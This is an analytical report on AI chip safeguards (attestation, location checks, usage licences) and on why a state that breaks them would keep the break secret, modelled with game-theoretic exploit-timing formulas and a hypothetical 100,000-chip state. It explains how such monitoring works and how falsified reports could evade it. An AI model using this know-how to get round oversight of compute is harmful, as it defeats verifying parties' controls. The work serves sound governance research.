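# Why states would hide breaks of AI chip safeguards, and how often such breaks would be discovered

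## Chip safeguards and the choice facing a state that breaks one

A chip safeguard is a feature in an AI chip, or attached to one, that reports, proves or limits what the chip does. AI chips are the processors companies use to train and run large AI models, and many of the leading ones are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the US company Nvidia. Training a leading model takes thousands of AI chips running for months. That many chips are harder to hide than code or data, so a government that wants to know what another country's AI developers are doing has reason to start with the hardware.

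Several proposals for governing AI build on this. For instance, two rival states might agree not to train any model above a certain size until outside experts have tested it for dangerous abilities, and each might rely on the other's chips to report what they are running. The *checked state* is the one whose chips and conduct are being verified, and the *verifying state* is the one relying on the safeguard's reports. In a mutual agreement, each state has both roles.

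The state being checked, though, keeps the chips in its own buildings and has an intelligence service. If that service finds a way to defeat the safeguard, the state can disclose the method or keep it secret and let the chips continue to report good behaviour. Secrecy looks like the better choice, since a false report is useful only while the other side believes it. It is harder to establish whether states would act this way and how long the break would go undiscovered.

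### How the safeguards work

An *attestation* is a signed message from a chip giving its identity, software or activity. The manufacturer stores a secret cryptographic key inside each chip and vouches for the matching public key. When the chip starts, it loads only software with an approved signature (secure boot) and computes a fingerprint of that software, a short number that changes if even one bit of the software does. The verifying state sends the chip a new random number, and the chip signs that number together with the fingerprint and sends both back. A valid signature shows that the message came from a genuine chip, the random number shows that it isn't a replay of an old message, and the fingerprint identifies the software.

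To attest to its workload, meaning the particular job it is doing, a chip would also have to keep a record of its computation. It could do this by fingerprinting a model's internal numbers at intervals during training, so that someone could later compare the record with the training run that the state declared. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, note that some of the underlying features are already common because they improve ordinary cybersecurity. The most important step here is confirming what code a chip is running, and where the model and data are, when the operator may be trying to disguise them. The paper lists this as an open research problem. The attestation is reliable only if the key stays secret and the fingerprinting code is intact, because someone with a copy of the key can sign any message, and corrupted code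 will give the genuine key a false record to sign.

Location verification checks only where a chip is. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives after 4 milliseconds came from at most 600 kilometres away. Light in optical fibre is about a third slower, so the practical limit is closer to 400 kilometres. An operator can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can make it seem nearer only with the chip's key, which would let a machine beside the server answer in the chip's place.

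Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is software that customers use to monitor their chips. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), it covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and judges their location from communication delays and telemetry, the operating readings that servers send out. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, which is enough to tell Malaysia from China.

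A usage licence restricts the chip as well as reporting on it. The chip runs at full speed only while it holds a licence, which is a small file signed by an issuer both states accept. The licence permits a set amount of use, such as a number of operations or weeks. Circuitry on the chip checks the signature, counts down the allowance, and slows or stops the chip when none is left. To get another licence, the operator has to satisfy the issuer that the work is permitted. Lawmakers have been wary of this sort of control. An early draft of the main US bill avoided any suggestion of mandatory kill switches and put off performance throttling until after a feasibility study, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Baker and colleagues are also cautious, and suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action.

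### Where the safeguards stand in December 2026

The products and bills closest to wide use deal with chips' location. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia said on 30 November it would require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, but gave no start date. The US Chip Security Act is not yet law. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and a House committee passed a version in March 2026. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee and the last lawmaker whose approval it needed, agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. The text of that bill had not been released a day later, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Even if the Act passes, it may not put a safeguard in any chip. The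 March text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported chips, but periodic audits at the customer's site would count as one. Treaty proposals are further off, and Baker and colleagues say that many of the technologies such treaties would need do not yet exist or have not been stress-tested.

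### What counts as a break

A *break* is a working way to defeat a safeguard while the safeguard continues to report compliance. Smashing a chip is not a break, because the reports stop and the verifying state will notice. A flaw, which is a mistake in a design or in code, is not a break by itself. Somebody has to turn it into an *exploit*, the code, device or procedure that uses the flaw, before any chip will send a false report.

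A state can also cheat by smuggling chips or building undeclared data centres, which keeps chips entirely out of the safeguard's reach. A break instead corrupts the evidence about declared chips, so inspectors may visit the building, count the racks and match the serial numbers without learning that anything is wrong. Baker and colleagues draw a similar distinction in their framework between checking that the other side's account of its declared computing is true and checking that no chips or data centres are missing from the account. The categories can overlap in practice, since a faked location reply is a break and its most likely purpose is to hide smuggling.

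The March text of the Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of forbidden destinations, including when there is evidence of spoofing or manipulation. This would catch clumsy attempts, but a successful break produces no failed check and a careful one leaves little evidence, so the duty to report might never arise.

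### A state with 100,000 chips

In a hypothetical case, a state declares 100,000 chips under an agreement that forbids any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations until outside experts have approved it. Every chip sends a daily attestation of its work. The state's intelligence service learns to make the chips report permitted work, such as weather modelling, while they do something else.

Suppose that each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and that a training run achieves 40% of this. The chips together then perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and reach the forbidden 10²⁶ in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. To keep the secret run smaller, the state could use only a tenth of the chips for it and leave the rest on permitted work, but the run would then take about 290 days.

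Baker and colleagues expect that safeguards on chips, and monitoring devices attached to them, "will likely be circumventable" until research has made substantial progress, and they name untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems. The argument in Washington has been about an easier problem, whether chips can be tracked at all. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the Act's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", while Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia staff told him privately that they could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays both positions from MIT Technology Review. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the bill, says that working prototypes already exist on Nvidia's H100 chips. Such a prototype shows that a chip can report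 its location when nobody interferes, but it is very little evidence of how the chip would perform after a national intelligence service had worked on it in a laboratory for two years.

### The service's five options

The service could tell the manufacturer, as an ordinary security researcher would. The manufacturer would then know who found the flaw, unless the service used an intermediary. The verifying state would probably hear soon afterwards, either from the security notice that accompanies the repair or from the company itself if it falls under that state's laws. The checked state would lose the break wherever the repair is applied (some hardware flaws can only be fixed by replacing the chip), and it would give rivals a hint of what its engineers can do. Reporting the flaw could still benefit the checked state. The agreement may be mutual, and if the verifying state's chips have the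 same flaw, leaving it unrepaired would let that state cheat too. Thieves might also use the flaw to reach the models and data that the same security features protect.

Announcing the break is more a political act than a technical one, and it tells everyone that the safeguard is unreliable. The service may publish its method or only demonstrate the result. If it only demonstrates the result, the manufacturer knows there is a flaw but still has to find it. A government might announce a break to sink an agreement it dislikes or to bargain for a different one. In doing so, it gives up the break and invites awkward questions about how long the service had the method before announcing it and what the 100,000 chips were doing during that time.

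Open use means running the forbidden work without hiding it. Breaking attestation or location checks for this purpose is nearly pointless, because a state that does not mind being seen in violation could simply switch the reports off. Breaking a licence is more useful because it unlocks the chips' own performance, and the extra computing is valuable regardless of what anyone else believes. The verifying state learns that the safeguard has failed but not how, so the method may keep working for a while. However, the agreement will probably collapse, and the checked state may face sanctions or a rival that stops holding back.

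A state that uses a break quietly runs forbidden work on some or all of its chips while reporting permitted work to the verifying state, which at first believes the reports. But the few people who found the flaw have to share the secret with the engineers who prepare the training run and the staff who operate the data centre, and any of them might talk. Power use and network traffic may not match the declared job. If the state ends up with a far better model than its declared computing could have produced, it needs a *cover*, a false but believable explanation such as a clever new algorithm. If the cover fails, the state loses both the break and the agreement, and it will struggle to get anyone to sign another.

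A state that holds the break in reserve complies for now. Its chips do permitted work, its reports are true, and only a handful of people know that the reports could be falsified. The state forgoes the forbidden computing and risks the break losing its value. The manufacturer may rewrite the software for unrelated reasons, newer chips may replace the old ones, or someone else may find the same flaw independently, which security researchers call *rediscovery*. In return, the state keeps a secret way to violate the agreement later. In a crisis, it could finish the forbidden run in about a month while its reports still looked normal. The verifying state can do little about this in advance, because an inspection of past workloads would find no forbidden run.

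The verifying state will keep trusting the reports only if the state that found the flaw uses it quietly or holds it in reserve, which is the reason to expect secrecy. That reason is weakest when the state is more worried about a rival using the flaw than it is interested in using the flaw itself, or when it expects someone else to find the flaw soon anyway.

### Why the evidence has to come by analogy

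No public evidence shows that any state has broken a safeguard built for AI governance, but little follows from this, because few such safeguards are in use, no treaty depends on one, and smuggling is an alternative. Faisal reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December that computers containing the company's chips are being smuggled into China. A state that had secretly broken a safeguard would also have taken care to leave no public trace. Evidence on how often such breaks would be discovered therefore has to come from older secrets, about which outsiders have had time to learn more.

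The closest technical parallel to a safeguard break is the *zero-day*, a flaw unknown to those who could fix it, or an exploit for such a flaw. The name refers to how many days defenders have had to prepare. Intelligence services find or buy zero-days to get into phones and computers, and a zero-day loses much of its value once the product's maker learns of it and users install the fix. A break that relies on an unreported chip flaw is also a zero-day, but the checked state owns the machines it is attacking and can take a few apart, whereas a spy normally attacks someone else's machine from a distance.

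*Signals intelligence* is intelligence from intercepted communications, including codebreaking. The agencies that collect it, such as the US National Security Agency and Britain's GCHQ, employ the kind of mathematicians and engineers who could break a chip safeguard. They also have long experience of using secrets without revealing that they know them, and of opponents who kept trusting a system after it had failed. Codebreaking is an imperfect parallel to breaking a safeguard, because the state being checked would be sending false messages rather than reading the other side's true ones.

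An *equities process* is a procedure for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret for the government's own use. The "equities" are the competing interests, chiefly those of spies who want to exploit the flaw and officials who must protect the country's own computers from it. The United States calls its version the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. These rules offer some direct evidence of how governments say they weigh secrecy against repair, but they deal mainly with flaws in ordinary commercial products, where no arms-control agreement depends on the decision.

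## Formal models of when a secret exploit is worth keeping

A state that keeps a break secret still has to decide when to use it. Using it now brings a gain but makes discovery more likely, while waiting risks losing the break before it is used. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, reduced this choice to a short formula. They adapted it from Axelrod's 1979 model of when to spring a surprise, and compared the problem to deciding when to mislead an enemy through a double agent. Their paper is about attacks on other people's computers and doesn't discuss chip safeguards.

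### The Axelrod–Iliev model

The owner of an exploit faces the same decision every year. It knows what it would gain by using the exploit this year (the stakes), but for later years it knows only the odds. It therefore picks a threshold in advance and uses the exploit only when the stakes reach it. The value of the exploit depends on five quantities:

- q is the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given year.
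- G is the average gain in the years when they do.
- w is the discount factor, the present value of one unit of gain a year from now. Axelrod and Iliev use 0.9.
- P is *persistence*, the chance that the exploit still works next year if the owner does not use it now.
- S is *stealth*, the chance that the exploit still works next year if the owner does use it now.

Let V be the value of holding a working exploit at the start of a year, before the owner knows the stakes. With probability q the owner uses it and gains G on average. The exploit survives with probability S and is then worth V again next year, or wV today, so this branch is worth G + wSV. With probability 1 − q the owner waits, gains nothing this year, and keeps a working exploit with probability P, which is worth wPV. Together:

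V = q(G + wSV) + (1 − q)wPV

Moving every term that contains V to the left and dividing gives:

V = qG / [(1 − wP) + q·w(P − S)]

The numerator is the expected gain per year. In the denominator, 1 − wP is the share of the value lost each year even if the exploit is unused, and q·w(P − S) is the extra loss from using it.

By the same reasoning, using the exploit in any single year at stakes s is worth s + wSV and waiting is worth wPV, so the owner should use it whenever s is greater than w(P − S)V. This threshold is the extra chance of losing the exploit through use, multiplied by what the exploit would be worth next year. If use adds no risk, S equals P and the threshold is zero, so there is no reason to wait.

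Axelrod and Iliev illustrate the formula with a die, so each year the stakes are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6. An owner with a threshold of 5 acts in a third of years and gains 5.5 on average when it does. The table gives the best threshold for some of the combinations they calculated. Stealth is half of persistence in the first four rows, and persistence stays at 0.8 in the last three.

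| Persistence (P) | Stealth (S) | Best threshold | Value (V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 1 | 3.66 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | 4.87 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 3 | 5.77 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 4 | 7.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 3 | 4.29 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 2 | 7.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 12.50 |

Persistence and stealth both make an exploit more valuable, but they have opposite effects on when to use it. A persistent exploit will still work later, so its owner can wait for a better occasion. Stealth favors using it sooner, because the owner has little reason to save an exploit that can be used without losing it.

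The best policy also depends on how much the stakes vary. If they never change, it is to use the exploit as soon and for as long as possible. A criminal living off stolen card numbers is roughly in this position. In international affairs, though, a few events matter far more than the rest. Axelrod and Iliev represent this by changing the payoffs on the die to 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. With a persistence of 0.8 and a stealth of 0.4, the best threshold under the formula then rises from the third face of the die to the fourth. They therefore warn defenders that quiet years are poor evidence of safety, because an attacker may be holding its best exploits for a crisis.

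One of Axelrod and Iliev's case histories concerns trade. In 2010 China controlled 97% of the world's exports of rare earths, minerals that electronics makers need, and it cut off supplies after Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler. Japan released him within three days, but importing countries then invested in other sources, so China could not use the same threat again. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that China acted too early, because the stakes were modest and its dominance would probably have lasted for years.

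These cases are only a weak test of the model. The authors often have to infer persistence or stakes from what a state did. For example, they take Iran's hasty 2012 attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco as a sign that Iran thought the stakes were high. Inputs chosen this way will fit almost any decision. The model is more useful for working out which quantities matter and how much.

### Hidden and open use of 100,000 chips

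The calculations here apply the formula to the hypothetical state with 100,000 chips. They are not in Axelrod and Iliev's paper, and the inputs are illustrative.

Suppose that forbidden computing is worth the same amount every year and that the state uses its break constantly. Then q is 1, persistence drops out because the break never sits idle, and the formula simplifies to V = G / (1 − wS). If w is 0.9, hidden use with a stealth of 0.95 is worth 6.9 years' gain, while open use with a stealth of 0.3 is worth 1.4. Open use would have to yield about five times as much a year to match hidden use.

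That comparison matters for a usage licence, because a state hiding its break may have to hold back most of the chips it could run at full speed if it used the break openly. The comparison hardly arises for attestation and location checks, because a state acting openly barely needs to break them.

A state that wants the forbidden computing mainly for a crisis must choose between using the break constantly and holding it until a crisis comes. Suppose the computing is worth 1 unit in an ordinary year and 20 in a crisis, a crisis comes in one year out of ten, and persistence is 0.95. If stealth is 0.8, constant hidden use is worth 10.4 units and holding the break is worth 12.6. If stealth is 0.9, constant use is worth 15.3 and holding is worth 13.4. The state should therefore cheat from the start only if it expects stealth above about 0.87, and otherwise comply until a crisis.

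Both policies keep the break secret. The formula does not include disclosure as an option, so it cannot show that secrecy is better. To compare secrecy with disclosure, the state would have to put a value on having the flaw repaired and weigh it against V.

### Why a break can hide itself

The user of an ordinary exploit has limited control over what might expose it, such as the target's security staff and network logs. But a chip safeguard is itself the main detector of cheating, so the work that makes cheating possible also makes it harder to detect.

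Suppose that honest reports have a 90% chance of exposing forbidden work each year, and that all other sources combined (power use, network traffic, informers) have a 5% chance. If the two are independent, a state that cheats without falsifying the reports has a 9.5% chance of going undetected for the year, and a break that lets it falsify them raises that chance to 95%.

Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly built to sabotage Iran's nuclear programme, had some of this quality. It changed the speed of the centrifuges at the Natanz enrichment plant while preventing the control panel from showing the change, and it erased itself when finished. Axelrod and Iliev recount that it avoided detection for 17 months. But its code accidentally escaped from the plant, which tampering with the control panel could not hide.

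A break has the same limitation because it controls little beyond the chips' reports, so the chance of detection through other channels limits its stealth. In the example above, adding an independent check with only a 20% yearly chance of catching the state would lower stealth from 0.95 to 0.76, and the value of constant hidden use from 6.9 years' gain to 3.2.

### What hiding costs

The formula treats the yearly gain as fixed, but keeping an exploit hidden usually reduces it. To keep the worm hidden, Stuxnet's designers made some centrifuges speed up in short bursts, which damaged them without destroying them. The worm disabled about 1,000 of the plant's 5,000 centrifuges, and Axelrod and Iliev estimated that this delayed Iran's programme by about six months. Wartime codebreakers likewise chose not to act on some of what they knew.

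The state with 100,000 chips could ration its cheating by putting only a tenth of them on the secret run. If its gain is proportional to the computing used, it would get a tenth of the full gain each year. Even if this continued forever, with a discount factor of 0.9 per year, the total would be worth exactly one year's full gain. The state could get as much by running all its chips for one year and then losing the break, so rationing this severe makes no sense if the break is the only thing at risk.

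Rationed use can make sense if discovery also brings sanctions or frees a rival to race ahead. If that further loss is L, and we assume for simplicity that the break fails only through discovery, the yearly chance of discovery is 1 − S. The expected yearly gain from hidden use is then G − (1 − S)L, which is positive only if L is less than G / (1 − S). Suppose full use has a stealth of 0.6, while rationed use has a stealth of 0.99 but yields a tenth of the gain. Full use is worthwhile only if L is less than 2.5 years' full gain, but rationed use is worthwhile up to a loss of 10 years' full gain. A state that expects to lose five years' full gain would reject full use and accept rationed use. Axelrod and Iliev say that such losses belong in the estimate of G, and they suspect that Stuxnet's planners gave too little weight to what would follow if the code escaped.

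A state that secretly uses an exploit also has to keep its false records consistent. If each of 100,000 chips sends a daily attestation, the state has to make 36.5 million messages a year agree with one another and with outside evidence such as the electricity bill. If it claims the chips are running weather forecasts, and the verifying state can ask to see some of them or rerun a sample of the work, it will have to run some forecasts for real. Those forecasts take up chips that it wanted for the secret work.

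Stealth falls as more people learn the secret. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each person has a one in a thousand chance of exposing the programme in a given year, independently of the others. A team of 20, perhaps enough to find the flaw, would have a 98% chance of keeping the secret for the year. A team of 500, perhaps enough to carry out the training run as well, would have a 61% chance.

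Finally, a state that invents a cover story for its results may have to do real research to support it. Hiding the results also makes them less useful, because a model that the state dares not sell, publish or discuss is worth less to it than the same model obtained openly. *Imposing Costs On Cyber Attackers* (2005), an American paper on defending networks, makes the related argument that adding human watchers forces attackers to adopt deeper and constantly changing cover identities, which makes the attackers less productive. If that is right, scrutiny has some value even when it catches nobody.

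With the earlier figures, secrecy would have to reduce the yearly gain by four-fifths before open use became the better choice. That is plausible if secrecy lets the state use only a small share of its chips. A verifying state might therefore make a break hardly worth using, even if it cannot detect the break.

### When the rival may know the flaw too

Axelrod and Iliev model an exploit with one owner, and other people affect the model only through the chance that the exploit stops working. They suggest a two-sided version for future research, though some two-sided models already existed. In *Would a 'Cyber Warrior' Protect Us?*, Moore, Friedman and Procaccia (2010) analysed a game in which either of two states may find a flaw in software they both use. A state that finds the flaw can keep it secret or tell the manufacturer, who repairs it at once for everybody. The finder does not know whether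 its rival has already found it.

A state that alone holds the flaw gains 1, and the other state loses 1. If both hold it, the gain and loss cancel out. Until someone repairs the flaw, each state also suffers a social harm of δ (delta), because criminals can exploit it too. A repaired flaw is worth 0 to both.

The main result is that mutual disclosure of every flaw is not stable unless δ is as large as the advantage itself. If a state knows that its rival reports everything it finds, then any flaw still open must be one the rival hasn't found. Each state therefore has a reason to keep such a flaw secret, since the worst that can happen is that the rival later finds it and has it repaired.

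The states will tolerate less social cost as rediscovery becomes more likely. The payoffs in the game imply that two equally skilled states will both keep their flaws secret if the social cost, δ, is below about 0.82 when the chance of rediscovery is 10%, 0.33 when it is 50%, and 0.05 when it is 90%. Moore and colleagues' best estimate for ordinary software was about 10%, which points towards stockpiling. When the social cost is too high for both states to stay silent, the less skilled one has more reason to disclose.

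When two states know about the same flaw, both would be better off if it were repaired, but neither can propose this without revealing what it knows. *ExTRUST* (2023) proposes a privacy-preserving system that states could use to reduce their stockpiles of exploits.

The fear that a rival holds the same flaw applies to a chip agreement only if the agreement is mutual and the two states use similar chips. Assuming that flaws can be repaired instantly is also optimistic for hardware.

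*A Game Theoretic Model of Strategic Conflict in Cyberspace* (Schramm, Alderson and colleagues, 2012), a report from the US Naval Postgraduate School, added time to the contest. An exploit becomes more powerful the longer its owner works on it, but the rival may find the same flaw in the meantime. As long as the exploit's improvement doesn't speed up over time, the owner should wait another round only if the improvement is worth more than the rival's chance of finding the flaw multiplied by the value of the rival's first attack. Suppose an exploit gains 1 unit of power each round up to a maximum of 5, while the rival has a 20% chance each round of finding the flaw and could then attack with 1 unit of power. Waiting a round gains the owner 1 unit against an expected loss of 0.2, so the owner should wait until the exploit reaches 5.

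In the game, both sides attack as soon as both know the flaw. This result depends on attacks being visible, since an attack reveals the flaw to everyone and ends the contest. Two states that had both broken the same safeguard would not face this pressure to act immediately. Each could falsify its own reports for years without spoiling the other's method, and each might believe that it alone was cheating.

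Schramm and colleagues also assume that each state knows at once when its rival has found the flaw. Bao, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2017), in *How Shall We Play a Game?*, objected that real states keep such discoveries secret. In their game, each player must estimate what the rival knows, and play lasts many rounds instead of one. An attack can also give the exploit away, because the target may capture the code and reuse it against the attacker, which they call a ricochet. The paper won the best-paper prize in a competition run by the US National Security Agency, according to Arizona State University (2019).

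When exploits can ricochet, disclosing a flaw is sometimes better than keeping it secret. In one example from Bao and colleagues, the first state gains 2 a round by attacking and its opponent gains 20. The opponent also has a 90% chance of reusing a captured exploit against the first state. The first state does best to disclose the flaw and repair its own machines, and neither side attacks. When they removed the ricochet and kept everything else the same, both sides attacked as soon as they could.

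This is the best formal case for disclosure in this group of models, but it applies poorly to chip safeguards. Attackers in the game are cautious because a rival could capture their attack code and use it against them. That risk is mostly absent with chip safeguards, because a break runs on the checked state's own chips in its own building, and only the false reports reach the verifying state. A rival has no attack code to capture unless inspectors take a chip away and find traces in it.

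### A defender that adapts, and odds that nobody knows

In the Axelrod–Iliev model, the target's vigilance affects P and S, but the target doesn't change its behaviour in anticipation of an attack. Johnson, Laszka and Grossklags (2015), in *Games of Timing for Security in Dynamic Environments*, let the defender choose how much to spend on protection at each moment. The attacker can use a new flaw at once or wait for the defender to relax, but every unused flaw has a constant rate, λ, of being found and repaired.

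In the model, using every flaw immediately can be a stable strategy for the attacker as long as the rate at which it finds new flaws falls no faster than 2λ, where λ is the rate at which unused flaws disappear. The factor of two arises because the defender's best response is to spend in proportion to the square root of the discovery rate. If discoveries decline at 2λ, spending declines at λ, so the damage from a delayed attack grows at λ. But the chance that the flaw still works falls at λ, which cancels the benefit of delay. If 5% of unused flaws disappear each year, discoveries can fall by about 10% a year before waiting becomes attractive.

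A verifying state will probably examine the chips most closely when an agreement is new, then move its engineers to other work. If the state being verified expects this, it has a reason to wait until scrutiny declines before using its exploit. Steady scrutiny would remove that reason to wait, but it would also encourage a state determined to cheat to start sooner.

The remaining assumption is that the exploit's owner knows its chances. In *CyGym* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2025), a simulation of attacks on computer networks, both sides know the range of possible exploits, but only the attacker knows which zero-days it has. The defender's position is close to that of a verifying state. However, the state being checked is also uncertain, because it cannot see everything its rival might be watching.

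*Disclose or Exploit?* (Chen, Han et al., 2020) simulated two states competing over a long series of flaws. For each flaw, a state chose whether to exploit it, and for how long, before disclosing it. States that updated their estimates as they went did better than states that always exploited or always disclosed. The result is encouraging for agencies that handle many software flaws, but a state may break only one or two chip safeguards in a decade. It would have little to learn from, and might discover that it had overestimated its stealth only by getting caught.

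Uncertainty about stealth does not necessarily make a state cautious. Suppose a state knows only that its stealth is equally likely to be 0.99 or 0.6. Constant hidden use is worth 9.2 years' gain in the first case and 2.2 in the second, or 5.7 on average. If the state knew its stealth was 0.795, the midpoint, it would expect only 3.5. The chance of a very long run of undetected cheating more than makes up for the chance of a short one, at least before counting any punishment.

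Better tools for finding flaws could change these numbers quickly. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) argue that AI agents let different parties find the same flaw cheaply and independently. They note that Mozilla used Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser before the model's public release. In their game, a defender benefits from having a better AI model than the attacker, but gets no head start if both have the same one. A chip manufacturer also knows its own designs, so it may be able to search them more thoroughly than a foreign intelligence service can.

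More searching would make a secret break less valuable, but Axelrod and Iliev point out that it also gives the owner a reason to use it sooner. In the earlier crisis example, suppose better searching cuts persistence from 0.95 to 0.6 and stealth from 0.8 to 0.5. The value of holding the break for a crisis drops from 12.6 units to 4.3, and the value of constant use drops from 10.4 to 5.3. The break is now worth less than half as much, but a state that would have complied until a crisis does better by cheating straight away.

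## When states reveal a secret capability or a rival's cheating

The Axelrod–Iliev formula includes only what a state gains by using an exploit. A state can also gain by letting a rival know it has one, and this is the best argument against assuming that states will always hide a break.

*Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long 2020) discusses clandestine capabilities, which are military abilities that rely on a weakness the other side could correct if it knew. For example, a way of disabling the enemy's missiles through their electronics may stop working altogether once the enemy learns of it, whereas a new tank would still work. A chip break is a clandestine capability in this sense.

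A secret capability can't deter anyone or win concessions. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) illustrates this with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union has built a machine that will destroy all life on earth in response to an attack, but has kept it secret from the Americans it was supposed to deter. A state could tell its rival about a capability, but the rival may not believe it. The state could prove its claim with a demonstration, but that may help the rival find a countermeasure.

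### When a secret is worth revealing

Earlier scholars mostly held that states have little reason to reveal secret military capabilities. Green and Long accept this for wars, when a state uses whatever will help it win. They also doubt that revealing a capability in a crisis achieves much. In a podcast interview, International Security's *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), Long explained that the adversary may back down, repair the weaknesses just revealed, and reopen the dispute two years later, unless the state has secured its gains by then. Revealing a capability can achieve more in a long peacetime rivalry, because it can change what the rival builds or persuade it not to compete.

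In *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, a CSIS study that also uses formal models, Jensen sees more use for revealing secret capabilities in a crisis. A state may reveal one as a substitute for military action, to reduce the risks of brinkmanship, or to make up for weakness on the battlefield. Likewise, a state that has broken chip safeguards might show that it could train a forbidden model without actually training one.

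Green and Long argue that a state is more willing to reveal a capability if it has other ways of doing the same job and could manage without this one. It is also more willing if the rival would struggle to respond because the repair is slow, expensive or beyond its engineers. States guard a capability most closely when they cannot replace it and a rival could easily counter it.

Their main evidence is the American hunt for Soviet submarines carrying nuclear missiles. In the 1960s the United States could track these submarines, which gave it one of its few sources of early warning that the Soviet Union was preparing for a major war. American officials kept this ability secret because they expected the Soviets to fix the weakness if they learned of it. John Walker, a spy in the US Navy, revealed it to them. The Soviet Union then built longer-range missiles and kept its submarines close to home,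 where its own forces could protect them. The United States took years to recover part of its ability to track them.

By the 1980s the Americans could track the submarines again, and this time they said so publicly, even in testimony to Congress. They had come to believe that Soviet shipbuilders would struggle to build quiet submarines whatever they learned. One former policymaker told Green and Long that the aim was to show the Soviets a mountain of American military and industrial strength too high to climb.

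Two smaller cases from the 1980s fit the same pattern. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States had a programme called CANOPY WING for disrupting Soviet military command systems, including those controlling nuclear forces. The United States kept the programme secret, and the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily. But the Reagan administration released intercepted radio conversations after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, to show that Moscow was lying about it. The United States had other ways of listening, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their communications.

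All these cases concern one country, and the account of CANOPY WING depends on reports from that country's opponent's spies. The submarine comparison is the most persuasive, because the same government treated a very similar ability differently after changing its mind about how well its rival could respond.

David Allison and Stephen Herzog responded to the article, and in *Correspondence* (2020) they and colleagues debated the risks of technological diffusion. A state that published its method for breaking a chip's safeguards would risk giving the method to every other country with the same chips, including countries whose cheating it wants to prevent.

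### How a chip break differs from a submarine hunt

Most states would struggle to find even one way to falsify a safeguard's reports, so a state that found one would have a reason to keep it secret. A state with a second break, or with an undeclared data centre, would lose less by revealing one break. However, engineers and inspectors would then look at everything else, and they might find the other break or the data centre too.

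How easily the rival could respond depends partly on where the flaw is. A manufacturer may be able to fix a software flaw with an update in a few weeks, but a flaw in the circuits may require replacing the chips. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, 100,000 new chips would cost $3 billion, and the manufacturer would first have to design and produce them. By Green and Long's reasoning, a state should therefore be more willing to reveal a hardware break than a software break.

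But the verifying state can also respond without any engineering. Soviet submarines were still noisy after Moscow learned that the Americans could hear them, whereas a verifying state that learns of a break can stop believing the chips' reports the same day. It can then demand inspectors or power records while it waits for a repair. A slow repair therefore does little to preserve the value of false reports. It does more to preserve the value of breaking a usage licence, because that break is useful even when the rival knows about it.

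A state can sometimes reveal what a capability does while hiding how it works. According to Green and Long, the United States apparently let the Soviets learn in the 1980s that its stealth aircraft were effective while feeding them misleading technical details. A 1988 CIA assessment found no sign of a Soviet system that could counter the aircraft. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, makes a similar point about weapons in general and says the difficulty is judging how much to reveal.

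Attestation suits this kind of demonstration. The verifying state's engineers could choose a random number, watch a chip run a forbidden program, and receive a validly signed but false message that the chip was forecasting the weather. They would then know the break was real, but only roughly where to look for the flaw.

Holmes also warns that a weapon too secret to practise with may fail when someone finally uses it. A state with a chip break can test the technical part on its own chips, but not how a rival's analysts would react to a month of false records. A state that has held a break in reserve for years may therefore be less confident than its engineers that it would work.

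### Discrediting the safeguard, or bargaining with it

A government that wants to sink a chip agreement by revealing a break would do best to act before the agreement takes effect, when it has made no promise it could have violated. It could then press for a different kind of verification, or for none. A government that plans to cheat would instead want the agreement to rely on a safeguard it could already defeat.

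A state might not need a real break to undermine a rival's confidence in the safeguards. Mahnken (2020), in *Selective Disclosure*, a report on American strategy towards China and Russia, suggests hinting at capabilities that do not exist to undermine a competitor's confidence. A vague claim that the chips' safeguards can be defeated might make a legislature that already has doubts about an agreement less willing to ratify it. The rival could respond by asking for a demonstration.

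Once the agreement is in force, a state might use a break to bargain for better terms. For example, a state that wants the limit on training runs raised from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁷ could privately demonstrate the break to the verifying state and argue that the lower limit is unenforceable anyway. The threat is strongest if a repair would take a long time, such as two years, and the higher limit might stay in place after the repair. But the verifying state could instead refuse and demand permanent inspectors, which would leave the state that revealed the break worse off.

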